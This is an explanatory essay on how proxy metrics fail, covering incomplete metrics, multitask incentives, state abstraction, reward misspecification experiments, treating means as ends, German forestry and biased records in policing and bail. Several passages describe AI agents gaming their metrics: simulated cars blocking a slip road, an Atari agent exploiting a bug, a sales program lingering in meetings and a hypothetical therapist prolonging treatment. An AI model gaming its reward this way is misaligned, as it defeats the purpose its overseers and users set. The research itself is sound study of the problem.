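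Suppose beauty is hard to measure, so the metric is happiness alone. The planner reduces beauty to 0 and raises happiness to about 4.25, which leaves U at about 4.25. This is a substantial loss if the world started at (3, 3), with U = 6. But if it started at (2, 2), with U = 4, fully optimising the incomplete metric leaves people slightly better off than doing nothing. Neth attributes this to the lower bound, which stops beauty from falling below 0.

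If beauty could fall as low as −10, the planner would push it all the way there for an extra 0.07 of happiness, and U would end near −5.7. Theorem 2 guarantees that some lower bound is low enough to do this much harm. The theorem doesn't settle whether features of the real world can fall that far.

The condition is too strong because it excludes every true objective with a floor. Suppose U can never go below some value, and set the standard u at that value. Every feasible state then meets the standard, and because the condition ignores lower bounds on the features, these states extend downwards without limit and the set isn't compact. But proxy failure doesn't depend on how bad the worst states can get. Neth replaces x + y with 1/(1 + e^−(x + y)), which ranks all states in the same order but stays between 0 and 1. The planner still reduces beauty to zero and ends far from the best state,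 even though the compactness condition no longer holds.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell set out to show when losses can be arbitrarily large, which is possible only if U has no floor. But a designer is more likely to want to know whether the planner will leave things worse than they were at the start. Neth offers two conditions that come closer to answering that question.

Minimal Balance holds if, in every feasible state where U is at its highest, some unmentioned feature is above its lower bound. By Theorem 1, if the planner then settles, it won't be at the best state. Actual Balance, a more demanding condition, holds if some unmentioned feature k starts above its lower bound and the starting state is better than every feasible state in which k is at its lower bound. The planner must then end up in a state worse than the start.

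In the world of happiness and beauty, Minimal Balance holds for both starting points. Actual Balance holds from (3, 3), because no feasible state without beauty is worth more than 4.25, but it fails from (2, 2). The recommender also satisfies Actual Balance, since the best state with no diversity is worth 17.3, less than the 18 the service started at. Both conditions carry over to an objective with a floor. Minimal Balance depends only on which states are best, and Actual Balance only on how states rank, so checking them doesn't require measuring how much better one state is than another.

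Actual Balance makes the argument against the metric short because it comes close to assuming the conclusion. Once we know that the planner will drive feature k to its lower bound, the condition is just that the starting state is better than any such outcome. So in a real case, the evidence has to come from comparing today's world with the best achievable world that has as little of k as possible. Neth considers an academic department that maximises its publication count and stops caring about the significance of its papers. He suggests that no number of papers would make up for minimal significance, which seems right. The corresponding claim is less obvious for a health ministry that measures waiting times and survival but ignores hospital food, because the best possible health service with dreadful food might well be better than the current one.

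He also offers some general support. If we think of features as parties bargaining over a fixed budget, a good settlement would hardly leave all the unrepresented parties with nothing. And the world as it is may be somewhat well-rounded for reasons that planners don't fully understand. These are reasons to expect balance, but not evidence that it holds for a particular metric. Still, Actual Balance needs only one vital feature among all those left out, so the more a metric omits, the more likely the condition is to hold. (How much is lost, and whether measuring more would be worth the expense, are separate questions.)

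### Actions that move several features together

All of these results rely on one step in the proof of Theorem 1, where lowering a feature the metric leaves out frees resources that the planner can use to raise its score. This step holds because the model assumes that the planner can adjust each feature separately and that every feature always uses some resources. Real planners choose actions, and most actions change many features at once.

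Suppose a hospital has ten spare nursing hours a week and a metric that counts infections with just one kind of bacterium. Each hour spent on better handwashing prevents one infection of that kind and one of another kind. If the hospital knows no other way to use the hours, it will spend all ten on handwashing and prevent 20 infections. The metric leaves out half of these, but it still leads the hospital to the best result it can get.

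Then a manager discovers that moving an hour from routine cleaning to a search for that one bacterium prevents two counted infections but allows three others. This scores twice as high as handwashing on the metric. By moving ten hours, the hospital prevents 20 counted infections and allows 30 others. The metric hasn't changed, but the hospital has found an action that reduces counted infections while increasing the others. A metric that has worked well for years may therefore fail when the planner becomes more capable.

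Some omitted features help the planner produce what it measures. A delivery firm that measures only parcels has no reason to cut its drivers' sleep to the minimum, because exhausted drivers deliver fewer parcels. When drivers sleep very little, an extra hour of sleep lets the firm deliver the same number of parcels with fewer resources, so Theorem 1, which assumes that every feature uses up resources, no longer holds. But the firm will protect sleep only until more of it stops increasing deliveries, and the drivers might well want more than that.

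Suppose people care only about x but give the planner y as a stand-in, because the two have usually risen together. Neth observes that Theorem 1 covers this case too, since its proof requires the metric, but not U, to rise with y. If x and y draw on the same budget, a planner that maximises y will drive x to its lower bound, and the old correlation will disappear. The correlation will survive if every available way of raising y also raises x, so the designer has to ask what actions the planner has, or might find, that would raise y without raising x.

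### Tasks that compete for a worker's attention

Economists studied this kind of competition between goals long before anyone applied it to machines. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) starts with a dispute about paying teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder. Opponents preferred a fixed salary because they expected teachers paid by test scores to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and skill in speaking and writing, which the tests didn't measure. Holmstrom and Milgrom identify the conditions under which a fixed salary is better.

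For the call-centre worker in Baker's model, the cost of effort was ½a₁² + ½a₂², so being quicker (a₁) didn't make care over callers' problems (a₂) any more tiring. Adding a term q·a₁a₂ to that cost links the two tasks. If q is positive, they are substitutes, and more effort on one makes extra effort on the other harder. If q is negative, they are complements, and more effort on one makes extra effort on the other easier. As before, a negative a₂ means she takes less care than she would without a bonus.

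With a bonus rate of 1 on speed and 0 on care, she chooses a₁ = 1/(1 − q²) and a₂ = −q/(1 − q²).

| q | Effort (speed, care) | Change in value if care is worth 1 | Change in value if care is worth 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 (complements) | (1.33, 0.67) | +2.00 | +3.33 |
| 0 (independent) | (1, 0) | +1.00 | +1.00 |
| 0.5 (substitutes) | (1.33, −0.67) | +0.67 | −0.67 |

Speed is worth 1 in every case. When the tasks are complements, the incomplete metric works better than when they are independent. When they are substitutes and care is the more valuable task, the employer would be better off paying no bonus.

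For this worker, Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula gives the best bonus rate as

b = (f₁ − q·f₂) / (1 + rσ²(1 − q²))

where f₁ and f₂ are the values of speed and care, r is her aversion to risk and σ² is the variance of the luck in the measurement. With substitutes, the top of the fraction shrinks as the unmeasured task becomes more valuable. Risk and luck make the bonus weaker but can't change its sign. If q is 0.5, care is worth 3 and she doesn't mind risk, b is −0.5, so the employer would ideally pay her to be slower.

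Holmstrom and Milgrom also consider a more extreme case, in which a homeowner hires a builder. The owner can measure whether the work finishes on time but can't measure attention to detail, and the job is worthless without it. The builder doesn't mind working up to a certain number of hours and doesn't care how he divides them between tasks, so on a fixed fee he is willing to divide them as the owner asks. But if the contract includes any bonus for finishing on time, however small, every hour spent on detail loses him money, so he spends none. A fixed fee is therefore the best contract the owner can offer, even if the builder doesn't mind risk.

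As in Theorem 1, the unmeasured feature ends up at its lower bound, but here the slightest incentive is enough to cause this because the builder is assumed to be indifferent between tasks. A builder with some pride in his work would not cut corners for a small bonus.

The paper's evidence fits the model but is only suggestive, because none of it comes from a test in which somebody changed the incentive and measured the neglected task. Completion bonuses were common in commercial construction but rare in home remodelling, where customers are less able to specify and check quality. Homeowners also change their minds a lot during the work, as Holmstrom and Milgrom acknowledge, and this would make a deadline hard to enforce. Among electronics firms, the best predictor of whether a company employed its own sales staff, instead of using independent agents, was how hard it was to measure each salesperson's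 sales. In fast food, franchisees kept at least 90 per cent of their sales, while managers of near-identical company-owned stores typically had no explicit bonus on sales or profits. In the model, franchisees can be given this stronger incentive because they own the long-term value of the store and so have a reason to look after it.

The model also implies that an employer can keep strong incentives by giving the tasks to different people. If one teacher covers basic skills and another covers higher-level thinking, at different times of day, the school can pay the first for test results without drawing effort away from higher-level thinking, because the two tasks no longer compete for the same teacher's effort. This works only when the tasks can be separated, and many can't. Speed and care in building a wall, for example, can't be assigned to different builders.

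*Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems* places both Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model and the multitask model in the principal–agent framework, and *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) applies the multitask result directly to AI. The remedy of a fixed wage can work for people because they do some unrewarded work anyway, out of habit, pride or interest, but a machine planner that chooses actions only by their score has no such reason to look after a feature outside the metric. Weakening the planner's incentives means making it search less hard or giving it some other reason to leave the feature alone.

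### How long the long run is

Theorem 1 describes where the planner ends up if it maximizes the metric, but not how long this takes or what happens on the way. In the recommender example, the designer is no worse off than at the start until the metric reaches 13.4, about 94 per cent of its maximum. A company that stopped before then, for lack of time or ideas, would have good reason to be satisfied with the metric.

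But Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that the harm can also start from the first moment, because a sufficiently wasteful planner could give up a huge amount of an unmentioned feature for a tiny improvement in its score. The only sure protection against such a planner is to switch it off immediately. They get a more useful result by assuming that the planner never sacrifices more than it needs to. Under this assumption, if the metric contains the features with the highest sensitivities, small improvements in the score also improve U, at least near the starting state. The designer can change the metric when this stops being true.

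Neth accepts that long-run results are only a first step, and that predicting the short run would take stronger assumptions about how the planner moves. In the model, only the planner changes the world. In practice, viewers may leave a service that has become monotonous, or a regulator may step in, before diversity reaches its lower bound. But outside events might equally push the world into a state where the metric no longer works, so Neth thinks it unwise to rely on them.

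Experience so far doesn't settle how much the long-run results matter. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, note that most reward hacking in earlier research was benign and that designers could typically fix it by changing the objective. They consider it unclear whether scenarios like Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's are easy to avoid. In their own model, simple or even random behaviour is safe, and catastrophe requires extraordinary competence. Under that model we would expect weak planners to fail mildly, so the mild failures seen so far are poor evidence about what strong planners would do.

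Adding the missing features to the metric would remove the incentive to reduce them to nothing, but it wouldn't guarantee a good result. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) studies a similar model in which the metric responds to every feature people care about. It gives a condition under which some of these metrics are still catastrophic, meaning that enough optimisation drives the expected value to people as low as it can go.

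## How a metric misdescribes the features it includes

A metric can include everything people care about and still describe some of it badly. A city measuring traffic has to choose between average speed, average journey time and queue length, and decide which roads to measure and at what hours. Each choice discards some information about the roads.

### Abstraction and merged states

Computer scientists call such a summary an abstraction. *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* (2022) defines a state abstraction as a map from states to descriptions. The features x(s) that a designer picks to represent an outcome are an abstraction in this sense. An abstraction merges states that get the same description.

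Suppose ten cars each drive the same ten kilometres at a steady speed, and people want short journeys.

| State | Speeds of the ten cars | Average speed | Average journey |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | All at 60 km/h | 60 km/h | 10 minutes |
| B | Five at 100, five at 20 | 60 km/h | 18 minutes |
| C | Nine at 70, one at 10 | 64 km/h | 13.7 minutes |

States A and B have the same average speed, so any formula based only on average speed gives them the same score, although the average journey is eight minutes longer in B. State C has a higher average speed than A but also a longer average journey, so a metric that gives higher speeds higher scores ranks C first. An unusual formula could score 60 km/h above 64 and so rank A above C, but no formula based only on average speed could rank A above B.

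When two states tie, the planner chooses between them on some other basis. If it also counts costs and B needs one fewer set of traffic lights, it will choose B.

Old records may not show this. If 95 per cent of the roads with an average speed of 60 km/h used to resemble A and the rest resembled B, the average journey at that speed took 10.4 minutes, and average speed seemed a good enough description. But a planner that can choose between A and B may produce B every time.

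A coarse description is harmless if the states it merges are equally good now and have the same possible futures. Such a grouping is called a bisimulation. *Adaptive state-action abstractions via rate-distortion* (2026) requires every action to bring the same immediate reward in both states, and the same probabilities of landing in each group of merged states afterwards. *Learning Causal State Representations of Partially Observable Environments* (2019) gives the example of a description that tracks where the dishes are and how dirty they are but ignores the wallpaper, which makes no difference to a robot washing up. The requirement about futures matters because two roads can have identical journey times now while a lorry is about to break down on one of them.

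This condition is sufficient but stricter than necessary. Two taxis may be heading for different places with equally good prospects of fares, and a company that cares only about fares can safely treat them as the same. *Extreme State Aggregation Beyond MDPs* (2014) proves that states with different futures can share a description if each action is worth the same in the long run from all of them. If those long-run values differ by up to ε, the best plan for the coarse description loses at most 2ε/(1 − γ)², where γ is the weight on the next step's reward relative to this one's. This bound is 200ε when γ is 0.9 and 20,000ε when γ is 0.99. The actual loss may be far smaller, but the guarantee against small mismatches weakens as the planner looks further ahead. *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction* (2017) develops similar bounds for four types of abstraction.

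All of these conditions depend on the true reward, so a designer who could check them fully would have little need for a proxy. It is easier to look for single counterexamples by imagining two situations that would get the same description and asking people whether they prefer one to the other.

### Three errors in one traffic simulation

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) sort wrong metrics into three kinds and illustrate them with simulated traffic. In one version, cars join a motorway from a slip road. A program controls the acceleration of a few cars, and the others follow a standard model of human driving. The program observes the position and speed of its own cars and of the cars directly in front of and behind them. The true reward favours short commutes and little acceleration.

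A metric can include the right features but get their relative importance wrong, which Pan and colleagues call misweighting. Suppose the true objective is to minimize a plan's commute time in minutes plus its acceleration, in some suitable unit. One plan has a commute of 20 and acceleration of 4, and another has 18 and 10. The first is better, with a total of 24 against 28. If the metric counts acceleration at a tenth of its proper weight, the totals are 20.4 and 19, and the planner picks the second. Any weight above a third of the proper one would have led to the right choice.

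An ontological error is using the wrong measure for a concept. Congestion could mean a long average commute or a low average speed, and the table of ten cars shows that these measures can give conflicting results. An error of scope is measuring over too narrow a range in space or time. If a city monitors speeds only on its motorways because monitoring every road costs too much, it may push the congestion onto local streets.

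Correcting the weights fully fixes a misweighted metric, because it already includes the right features. The other errors may require new measurements. For example, the length of a queue on a side street can't be calculated from motorway speeds.

### Nine proxies in four environments

Pan and colleagues built nine proxies across four simulated environments, trained agents on each proxy, and scored the agents by the true reward. They varied capability mainly by scaling the agent's neural network by factors of a hundred to ten thousand. As a check, they also varied training time, the precision of the agent's actions and the quality of its observations. The table shows whether the true reward fell as agents became more capable, and whether the fall came with an abrupt change in behaviour.

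| Environment | Flaw in the proxy | Error | True reward fell | Abrupt change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Too small a penalty for acceleration | Weights | No | No |
| Traffic | Too small a penalty for lane changes | Weights | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Speed replaces commute time | Stand-in | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Speed measured only near the merge | Range | Yes | Yes |
| Covid policy | Too small a penalty for harm to health | Weights | No | No |
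| Covid policy | Political cost ignored | Stand-in | Yes | Yes |
| Atari game | Too little weight on smooth movement | Weights | No | No |
| Atari game | Penalty for shooting | Stand-in | No | No |
| Blood glucose | Health risk replaces cost | Stand-in | Yes | No |

When the metric was average speed instead of commute time, programs with small networks merged their cars onto the motorway, which slowed the other traffic slightly. Programs with larger networks kept their cars stopped on the slip road. This raised average speed, because the cars on the motorway no longer had to slow down and far outnumbered the stopped ones, but it also lengthened the average commute. The arithmetic resembles that of state C. If nine cars drive at 70 km/h and the tenth stands still and never arrives, average speed is 63 km/h, which is higher than in state A.

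In the Covid simulation, an agent tightened or relaxed social distancing rules in a population modelled on Austin, Texas. Larger agents tightened the rules earlier, which kept both intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low. But people would have faced strict rules with few visible signs of infection, and the true reward included the political cost of that. (Pan and colleagues count this as a wrong stand-in, though it is close to omitting a feature entirely.)

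One wrong proxy reward was harmless. In the Atari game Riverraid, a player earns points partly by shooting enemies. Researchers instead rewarded agents for surviving while shooting as little as possible. Larger agents shot less but flew better, so they survived longer and scored more points by passing checkpoints. Some agents, however, found a bug that stopped the plane at the start of the level, where they could survive without doing anything.

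Only one of the four misweighted proxies lowered the true reward, while three of the four wrong stand-ins did, as did the one proxy with too narrow a range. We would expect roughly this pattern if weights can be somewhat wrong without changing which plan ranks first. But the researchers designed the nine proxies themselves, so these fractions don't estimate how often real metrics fail. A proxy marked "no" in the table could also still lower the true reward with more training. When the researchers trained an agent for longer with too little weight on smooth movement, its true reward first rose and then fell.

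Most of the proxies weren't obviously bad, either. The researchers measured the correlation between proxy and true reward early in training and again at the highest proxy score. In most cases the correlation was lower at the second measurement but still strongly positive. The only proxy with a negative correlation was speed, which was used in place of commute time.

### Later work on the same environments

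These results came from simulators in 2022, and later researchers have mostly used the environments to test fixes. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) confirmed that average speed in the traffic simulation is a reasonable proxy as long as the cars drive as people do, because higher speeds then go with shorter commutes. But a program trained on speed stopped indefinitely on a slip road, which human drivers hardly ever do, and higher speeds no longer went with shorter commutes.

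They measured the true reward in thousands, and scores closer to zero were better. Human-like driving scored −2.28 and a program trained only on speed scored −57.38. When they also penalised the program for straying from the situations and actions typical of human-like driving, it scored −1.15, close to the −0.93 of a program trained directly on the true reward. The same approach helped less with Covid policy, where its best version raised the score from −12.26 to −10.24, while training on the true reward reached −2.65. Each penalised score is the best from several penalty strengths, which the experimenters could compare only because they had the true reward. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, point out that designers can't make this comparison in practice. Liu and colleagues also found that policies trained by this method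 still visited some situations that the reference policy never did.

The glucose environment shows that whether an objective is "misspecified" depends on someone's purpose. Pan and colleagues' agent gives insulin to a simulated patient with type 1 diabetes. Its proxy is the patient's health risk, and the true reward is the expected cost of treatment, from the point of view of a patient short of money. At their prices, avoiding one emergency visit ($1,350) would pay for about 4,200 units of insulin (at $0.32 each), but larger agents gave so much extra insulin that their treatment still cost more. Laidlaw and colleagues reversed the two roles, treating health as the true objective and using a faulty proxy that prioritized the cost of insulin.

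Another repair keeps the proxy and learns a correction to it. In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) train a program on the proxy and collect preferences between its behaviour and that of a reference policy. They use these preferences to lower the score of steps that the proxy overrates. A person who saw cars blocking a slip road would prefer ordinary driving, so the correction would lower the score for blocking. The correction can use everything in the program's description of the road, so it may distinguish states that have the same average speed.

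The repaired rewards led to better behaviour than the reference policy in traffic, Covid policy, glucose control and a small tomato-watering game. In traffic, the method wasn't significantly better than every alternative, and in glucose control, training for much longer made the results worse. The preferences came from a simulated judge with access to the true reward, so the experiments don't show how well the method would work with real people, who might not notice what was wrong.

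### Scoring a means as if it were an end

A metric can distinguish every relevant state and still reward the wrong ones. People want some things for their own sake and others only for what they lead to. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) uses a three-state example to show how badly a planner can go wrong if its metric is even slightly wrong about which is which.

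In one illustration, a sales program spends most days looking for a buyer, which is worth 0 to the company. Each day it looks, it has a chance ε of finding one. It then holds a meeting, which costs the company 1. If the program moves on, it signs a contract worth M the next day and then starts looking again. It can also stay in the meeting for another day, which costs another 1. The company wants the highest average reward per day.

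Let ε be 0.01 and M be 100. Since every contract comes out of a meeting, somebody tries to encourage meetings by scoring each day of meetings as +1 instead of −1.

| Plan | Days looking | Days in meetings | Days with a contract | True average | Average on the metric |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always move on | 98% | 1% | 1% | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Stay in the first meeting | 0% | 100% | 0% | −1 | 1 |

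(The second row leaves out the search for the first buyer, which has no effect on the long-run average.)

The program finds one buyer and never leaves the meeting. No plan has a lower true average. The program stays, even though a day of meetings earns only a hundredth of the reward for a contract, because it can collect that small reward every day, while each contract sends it back to a search that lasts a hundred days on average.

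Staying wins whenever the score for a meeting is above εM/(1 + ε), which is 0.99 here. If the program found a buyer on one day in ten, the threshold would be about 9.1, and a score of 1 would do no harm. A score of M/20 makes staying win if ε is below 1/19.

Marklund and colleagues state the general result in terms of a state's value, which is the total future reward, above the long-run average, expected from that state under the best plan. In the story, a meeting has a value 97 higher than a day of looking, because a contract follows it. If the metric is (1 − β) × reward + β × value, then with these numbers a β of just over 0.02 is enough to keep the program in the meeting. They prove that for any fixed minimum of β above zero, however small, the highest-scoring plan is the worst possible plan if contracts are valuable enough and buyers rare enough.

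Such blends can arise when people supply the rewards through comparisons, as happened with the ladder in *Montezuma's Revenge*. Marklund and colleagues prove that if people compare single steps from the same starting point and choose by what each step will lead to, the usual fitting procedure recovers the value of each state instead of its reward, even with unlimited data. Comparisons of longer clips should produce a mixture of reward and value.

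The theorem about small blends covers only the three-state example, but it suggests that the danger is greatest when people can seldom return to the goal and a planner can easily linger at a step on the way. Marklund and colleagues imagine an AI therapist for obsessive-compulsive disorder, trained on a metric that rewards sessions in which the patient resists a compulsion for a minute. Curing the patient would end these rewards, so the therapist might keep setting one-minute exercises indefinitely. Real cases with hand-written rewards are milder. In 1998 Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm described a simulated cyclist they had rewarded for moving closer to its goal. It learned to ride in circles around the goal, collecting the reward whenever it approached.

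In 1999, Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell published a remedy for designers who write such bonuses by hand. The designer rewards progress but subtracts the same amount when the progress is undone or used up. The sales program would gain 2 points on entering a meeting and lose 2 on leaving it, while each day of the meeting would keep its true penalty of 1. The bonus would then cancel out over every cycle, and the program would gain nothing by lingering. But the designer has to know which part of the reward is the bonus, and a reward learned from comparisons doesn't separate the bonus from the rest.

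### Scientific forestry in Germany

People can also make a coarse description accurate by changing the world to fit it. In *Seeing Like a State* (1998), the political scientist James C. Scott argues that German foresters did this from the late eighteenth century, beginning in Prussia and Saxony. Their rulers wanted a steady income from wood, so the foresters needed to know how much wood the forests held.

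Johann Gottlieb Beckmann sent assistants through a sample of forest with nails in five colours, one for each size of tree. They marked every tree with the matching nail, then worked out how many trees of each size there were by subtracting the nails left over from the number they had started with. Foresters calculated how much wood a standard tree of each size contained and drew up tables of what a stand of a given age would yield.

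These tables counted usable wood and left out grazing, medicinal plants and much else that villagers took from the forest. A mixed stand of beech, oak and spruce could look the same in them as a stand of spruce alone. The two stands might bring the treasury nearly the same income that year, but they could have quite different futures because their soil and their resistance to storms and insects differed.

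Foresters later replaced many mixed forests with same-age rows of Norway spruce or Scots pine, which were easier to count, fell and sell. The first crop often grew very well. Scott, following the German forester Richard Plochmann, attributes this to the rich soil the old forest had left behind. Growth declined in later crops, and Plochmann put the loss at 20 to 30 per cent after two or three generations of pure spruce. He thought the harm had taken about a century to become clear, so a forester who had trusted the tables would not have lived to see it.

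Scholars have several doubts about this account. Scott uses it partly as a metaphor for state planning and relies on other people's research. He applies the word *Waldsterben* ("forest death") to the worst cases, but Germans began using the term widely only in the early 1980s, for damage they blamed mainly on air pollution. The historian Joachim Radkau has questioned whether the wood shortage officials used to justify reform was as severe as they claimed. Richard Hölzl's history of the reforms describes long conflicts over forest use, so the foresters' plans were not simply imposed on the land. Foresters also criticised one another. Karl Gayer, a Munich professor, published a well-known case for mixed forests in 1886.

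The evidence on growth is mixed as well. Many of the forests that spruce replaced were already in poor condition. Villagers had also raked up fallen leaves for animal bedding, which removes nutrients from the soil, so spruce may not be the only cause of the poor growth. In a 1999 review of plantation forestry, Julian Evans attributes the best-known decline, in Saxony, largely to planting spruce on unsuitable sites, and reports that young spruce in the region was growing faster than it had 50 or 100 years earlier. Nitrogen from air pollution may account for some of that recovery. If Evans is right, foresters in Saxony did more harm by treating dry lowlands like the cool uplands where spruce grows naturally than by treating different tree species as interchangeable.

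## When the records are a biased sample of the world

Beckmann's assistants marked every tree in the part of the forest they walked through. If they had kept close to the roads, where woodcutters had already taken the largest trees, they would have counted accurately but misled the treasury about the rest of the forest. A metric M(x(s)) can rank states as people would even when the records d come from an unrepresentative part of the world.

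### Looking where looking is easy

In an old joke, a policeman finds a drunk searching for his keys under a streetlight. The drunk admits that he lost them in the park, but says he is searching under the streetlight because the light is better. Researchers call this habit of searching where it is easiest the "streetlight effect".

Planners often have good reason to inspect some places more than others, because inspections cost money. Suppose a council has two districts with 100 potholes each. Its inspectors are based in the north, so they cover 80 per cent of the northern roads each year and only 20 per cent of the southern ones. They record 80 potholes in the north and 20 in the south. If the council divides its repair budget in the same proportion, the north gets four times as much money for the same number of potholes, even though every record is accurate. A council that knows its inspectors'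 coverage can correct for this by dividing each count by the share of roads inspected (80/0.8 and 20/0.2 are both 100), but many planners don't know their coverage.

Crime is harder because an offence is recorded only if somebody reports it and the police accept the report, as *Improving the Fairness of Deep-Learning, Short-term Crime Prediction with Under-reporting-aware Models* (2024) explains. In its example from Kensington, middle-class residents usually report crimes and have their reports accepted. The police tend to reject reports from the white working class, and racially mixed communities are less willing to report at all. A low count could therefore result from little crime, little trust in the police or police rejection of reports. *Urban Representation Learning for Identifying Potential Disparities in Crime Reporting* (2026) proposes comparing places with similar crime records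 to find unusual reporting, but cautions that an unusual pattern is not an estimate of missing crime.

It is still unclear whether police commanders allow for such gaps. In 2025, researchers registered an experiment to test this, *Selection Neglect in Policing Decisions*, in which senior Colombian officers would judge hypothetical neighbourhoods from their reported crimes.

### Seeing only what survived

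During the Second World War, the statistician Abraham Wald worked out how to estimate how vulnerable each part of an aircraft was from the damage on aircraft that came home. Suppose enemy fire hits 100 aircraft once in the engine and another 100 once in the fuselage, and 40 of the first group return and 95 of the second. The mechanics count 40 holes in engines and 95 in fuselages, so a planner who puts armour where most of the holes are will protect the fuselage. That can save at most 5 aircraft, while armour on the engines could save up to 60.

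Nobody could inspect the lost aircraft, so Wald had to assume how hits were distributed over the parts of all aircraft, including the lost ones. If gunners hit engines and fuselages equally often, the shortage of engine holes among the survivors indicates how deadly engine hits are. But the same shortage could arise because gunners rarely hit engines, in which case it would be no reason to move the armour.

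Investors face the same problem when they judge a strategy by the funds on sale today, because badly performing funds tend to close. Edwin Elton, Martin Gruber and Christopher Blake (1996) avoided it by following every American mutual fund in their data that existed at the end of 1976, including those that later disappeared. They found that counting only the surviving funds overstated performance by about 0.9 percentage points a year.

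### Outcomes that depend on an earlier decision

A judge deciding on bail wants to know whether the defendant will return to court, but if she jails him, nobody finds out. A bank likewise never learns whether a rejected applicant would have repaid the loan. Machine learning researchers call this the selective labels problem, a label being the outcome that a program learns to predict. Chen, Li and Mao (2023), in *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers*, write the true outcome as Y\* and the past decision as D. The record contains Y\* if D = 1 and a blank if D = 0. The same problem occurs in the hospital sepsis data that *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) studies, where learning a patient's true status depends on whether a doctor ordered a test.

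The blanks matter more when judges use information that isn't in the file. Suppose 1,000 defendants have identical files, but 600 of them have an employer in court who promises to keep their job open. If released, 10 per cent of those 600 would fail to return, compared with 40 per cent of the other 400. The judge releases the 600 and jails the rest. A program trained on the outcomes learns that defendants with this file fail to return 10 per cent of the time. If the court then releases all 1,000 on the program's recommendation, it will expect 100 of them to fail to return, but 220 will.

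*The Selective Labels Problem* (2017), by Himabindu Lakkaraju and colleagues, offers a partial solution called contraction. It requires judges who differ in leniency and hear similar defendants, ideally because the court assigns cases at random. Suppose a lenient judge hears 1,000 cases and releases 900 people, of whom 120 fail to return. A stricter judge also hears 1,000 cases but releases only 800 people, of whom 102 fail to return. To compare a program with the stricter judge, an analyst has the program pick the 100 people with the highest predicted risk from the lenient judge's 900 and treats them as jailed. The court has records of what all 900 did, so the analyst doesn't have to guess how anyone the judges actually jailed would have behaved. If 45 of the 100 failed to return, 75 failures remain among the other 800, compared with the stricter judge's 102, so the program does better at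 the same release rate.

Contraction can't test a program at a higher release rate than the most lenient judge's. It also leaves in jail the 100 people that judge jailed, so it can't show what would happen if the program released some of them.

Chen and colleagues call contraction a heuristic and ask what the judges' disagreement can establish in general. In the example, the lenient judge released 100 more people and had 18 more failures, which suggests a failure rate of 18 per cent. That rate holds for all defendants only if the hidden facts that make someone risky are unrelated to how much the judges differ over him. Chen and colleagues consider the conditions for an exact answer too strong. Without that assumption, the lenient judge's cases, with 120 known failures and 100 unknown outcomes, show only that the true rate is between 12 and 22 per cent. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic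 Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) also derives only partial answers when judges act on information outside the file.

Another approach is to infer some of the missing outcomes. If experts consistently reject a certain type of case, *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021) uses their agreement as evidence about the outcome. This helps with cases that nobody approves, but the experts may all be making the same mistake.

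### An urn with six red balls and four black

In the bail example, the judges had made their selection before anyone trained the program. If a planner also decides where to gather new data, its plans determine what it learns next. Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017) modelled this with an urn in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*. In their model, the planner doesn't gain by altering what anyone sees, and every officer is honest.

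Two districts, A and B, have the same true crime rate. The police have 6 past crime records from A and 4 from B, perhaps only because an officer used to prefer patrolling A. Each day one officer visits one district, chosen with a probability equal to its share of the records. If he finds a crime, he adds a record for that district, while nobody records anything in the other. This is the same as drawing a ball from an urn that contains 6 red balls for A and 4 black balls for B, putting it back, and adding another of the same colour whenever the officer finds a crime.

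The next new record comes from A with probability 0.6, which would give A 7 records out of 11. Otherwise A has 6 out of 11. Its expected share is therefore

0.6 × 7/11 + 0.4 × 6/11 = 6.6/11 = 0.6

The same calculation applies after every later record, so A's expected share stays at 60 per cent, though the correct share is 50 per cent.

In any one city, the share moves around by chance before it settles. Its final value follows a beta distribution with parameters 6 and 4, with a mean of 0.6 and a standard deviation of about 0.15. In about a quarter of cities, B would end up with most of the patrols. If the police had started with 600 and 400 records, the standard deviation would be only 0.015, and nearly every city would keep its original imbalance. Collecting more data this way doesn't help, because the officer keeps sampling the districts in the proportions he is trying to check. If he chose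 a district each morning by tossing a fair coin instead, the new records would split evenly in the long run.

Now suppose a visit to A finds a crime 10 per cent of the time and a visit to B 11 per cent of the time. B has 52.4 per cent of the crime, and Ensign and colleagues assume that it should get that share of the patrols. When B gets half of the patrols, it supplies 52.4 per cent of the new records. When it gets 75 per cent, it supplies 76.7 per cent, and when it gets 90 per cent, it supplies 90.8 per cent. B's share of the new records is always larger than its current share of the patrols, so its share of the patrols tends to 100 per cent.

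That limit may be extremely far off. In this model, A's records would have to grow about 3.5-billion-fold for B's share to rise from half to 90 per cent. If B had twice A's crime rate, they would have to grow only ninefold. Software that discards old records shifts faster, because recent patrols make up more of its data. But when two districts have nearly equal crime, an old imbalance that persists is a greater practical danger than one district ending up with every patrol.

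### Reports from victims

Police also learn of crimes from calls, which victims can make whether or not a patrol is nearby. In the model, the effect of these reports depends on whether true crime rates differ. If the rates are equal and residents of both districts report crimes at the same rate, A's share eventually falls from 60 per cent to the correct 50, even when reports are given only a small weight.

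If true rates differ, reports weaken the loop without removing it. Suppose B has twice as much crime as A, so the correct share for B is 67 per cent. Ensign and colleagues' formula gives these long-run results:

| Weight on residents' reports | Weight on patrols' discoveries | B's share of patrols |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 100% |
| 10% | 90% | 91% |
| 50% | 50% | 73% |
| 100% | 0% | 67% |

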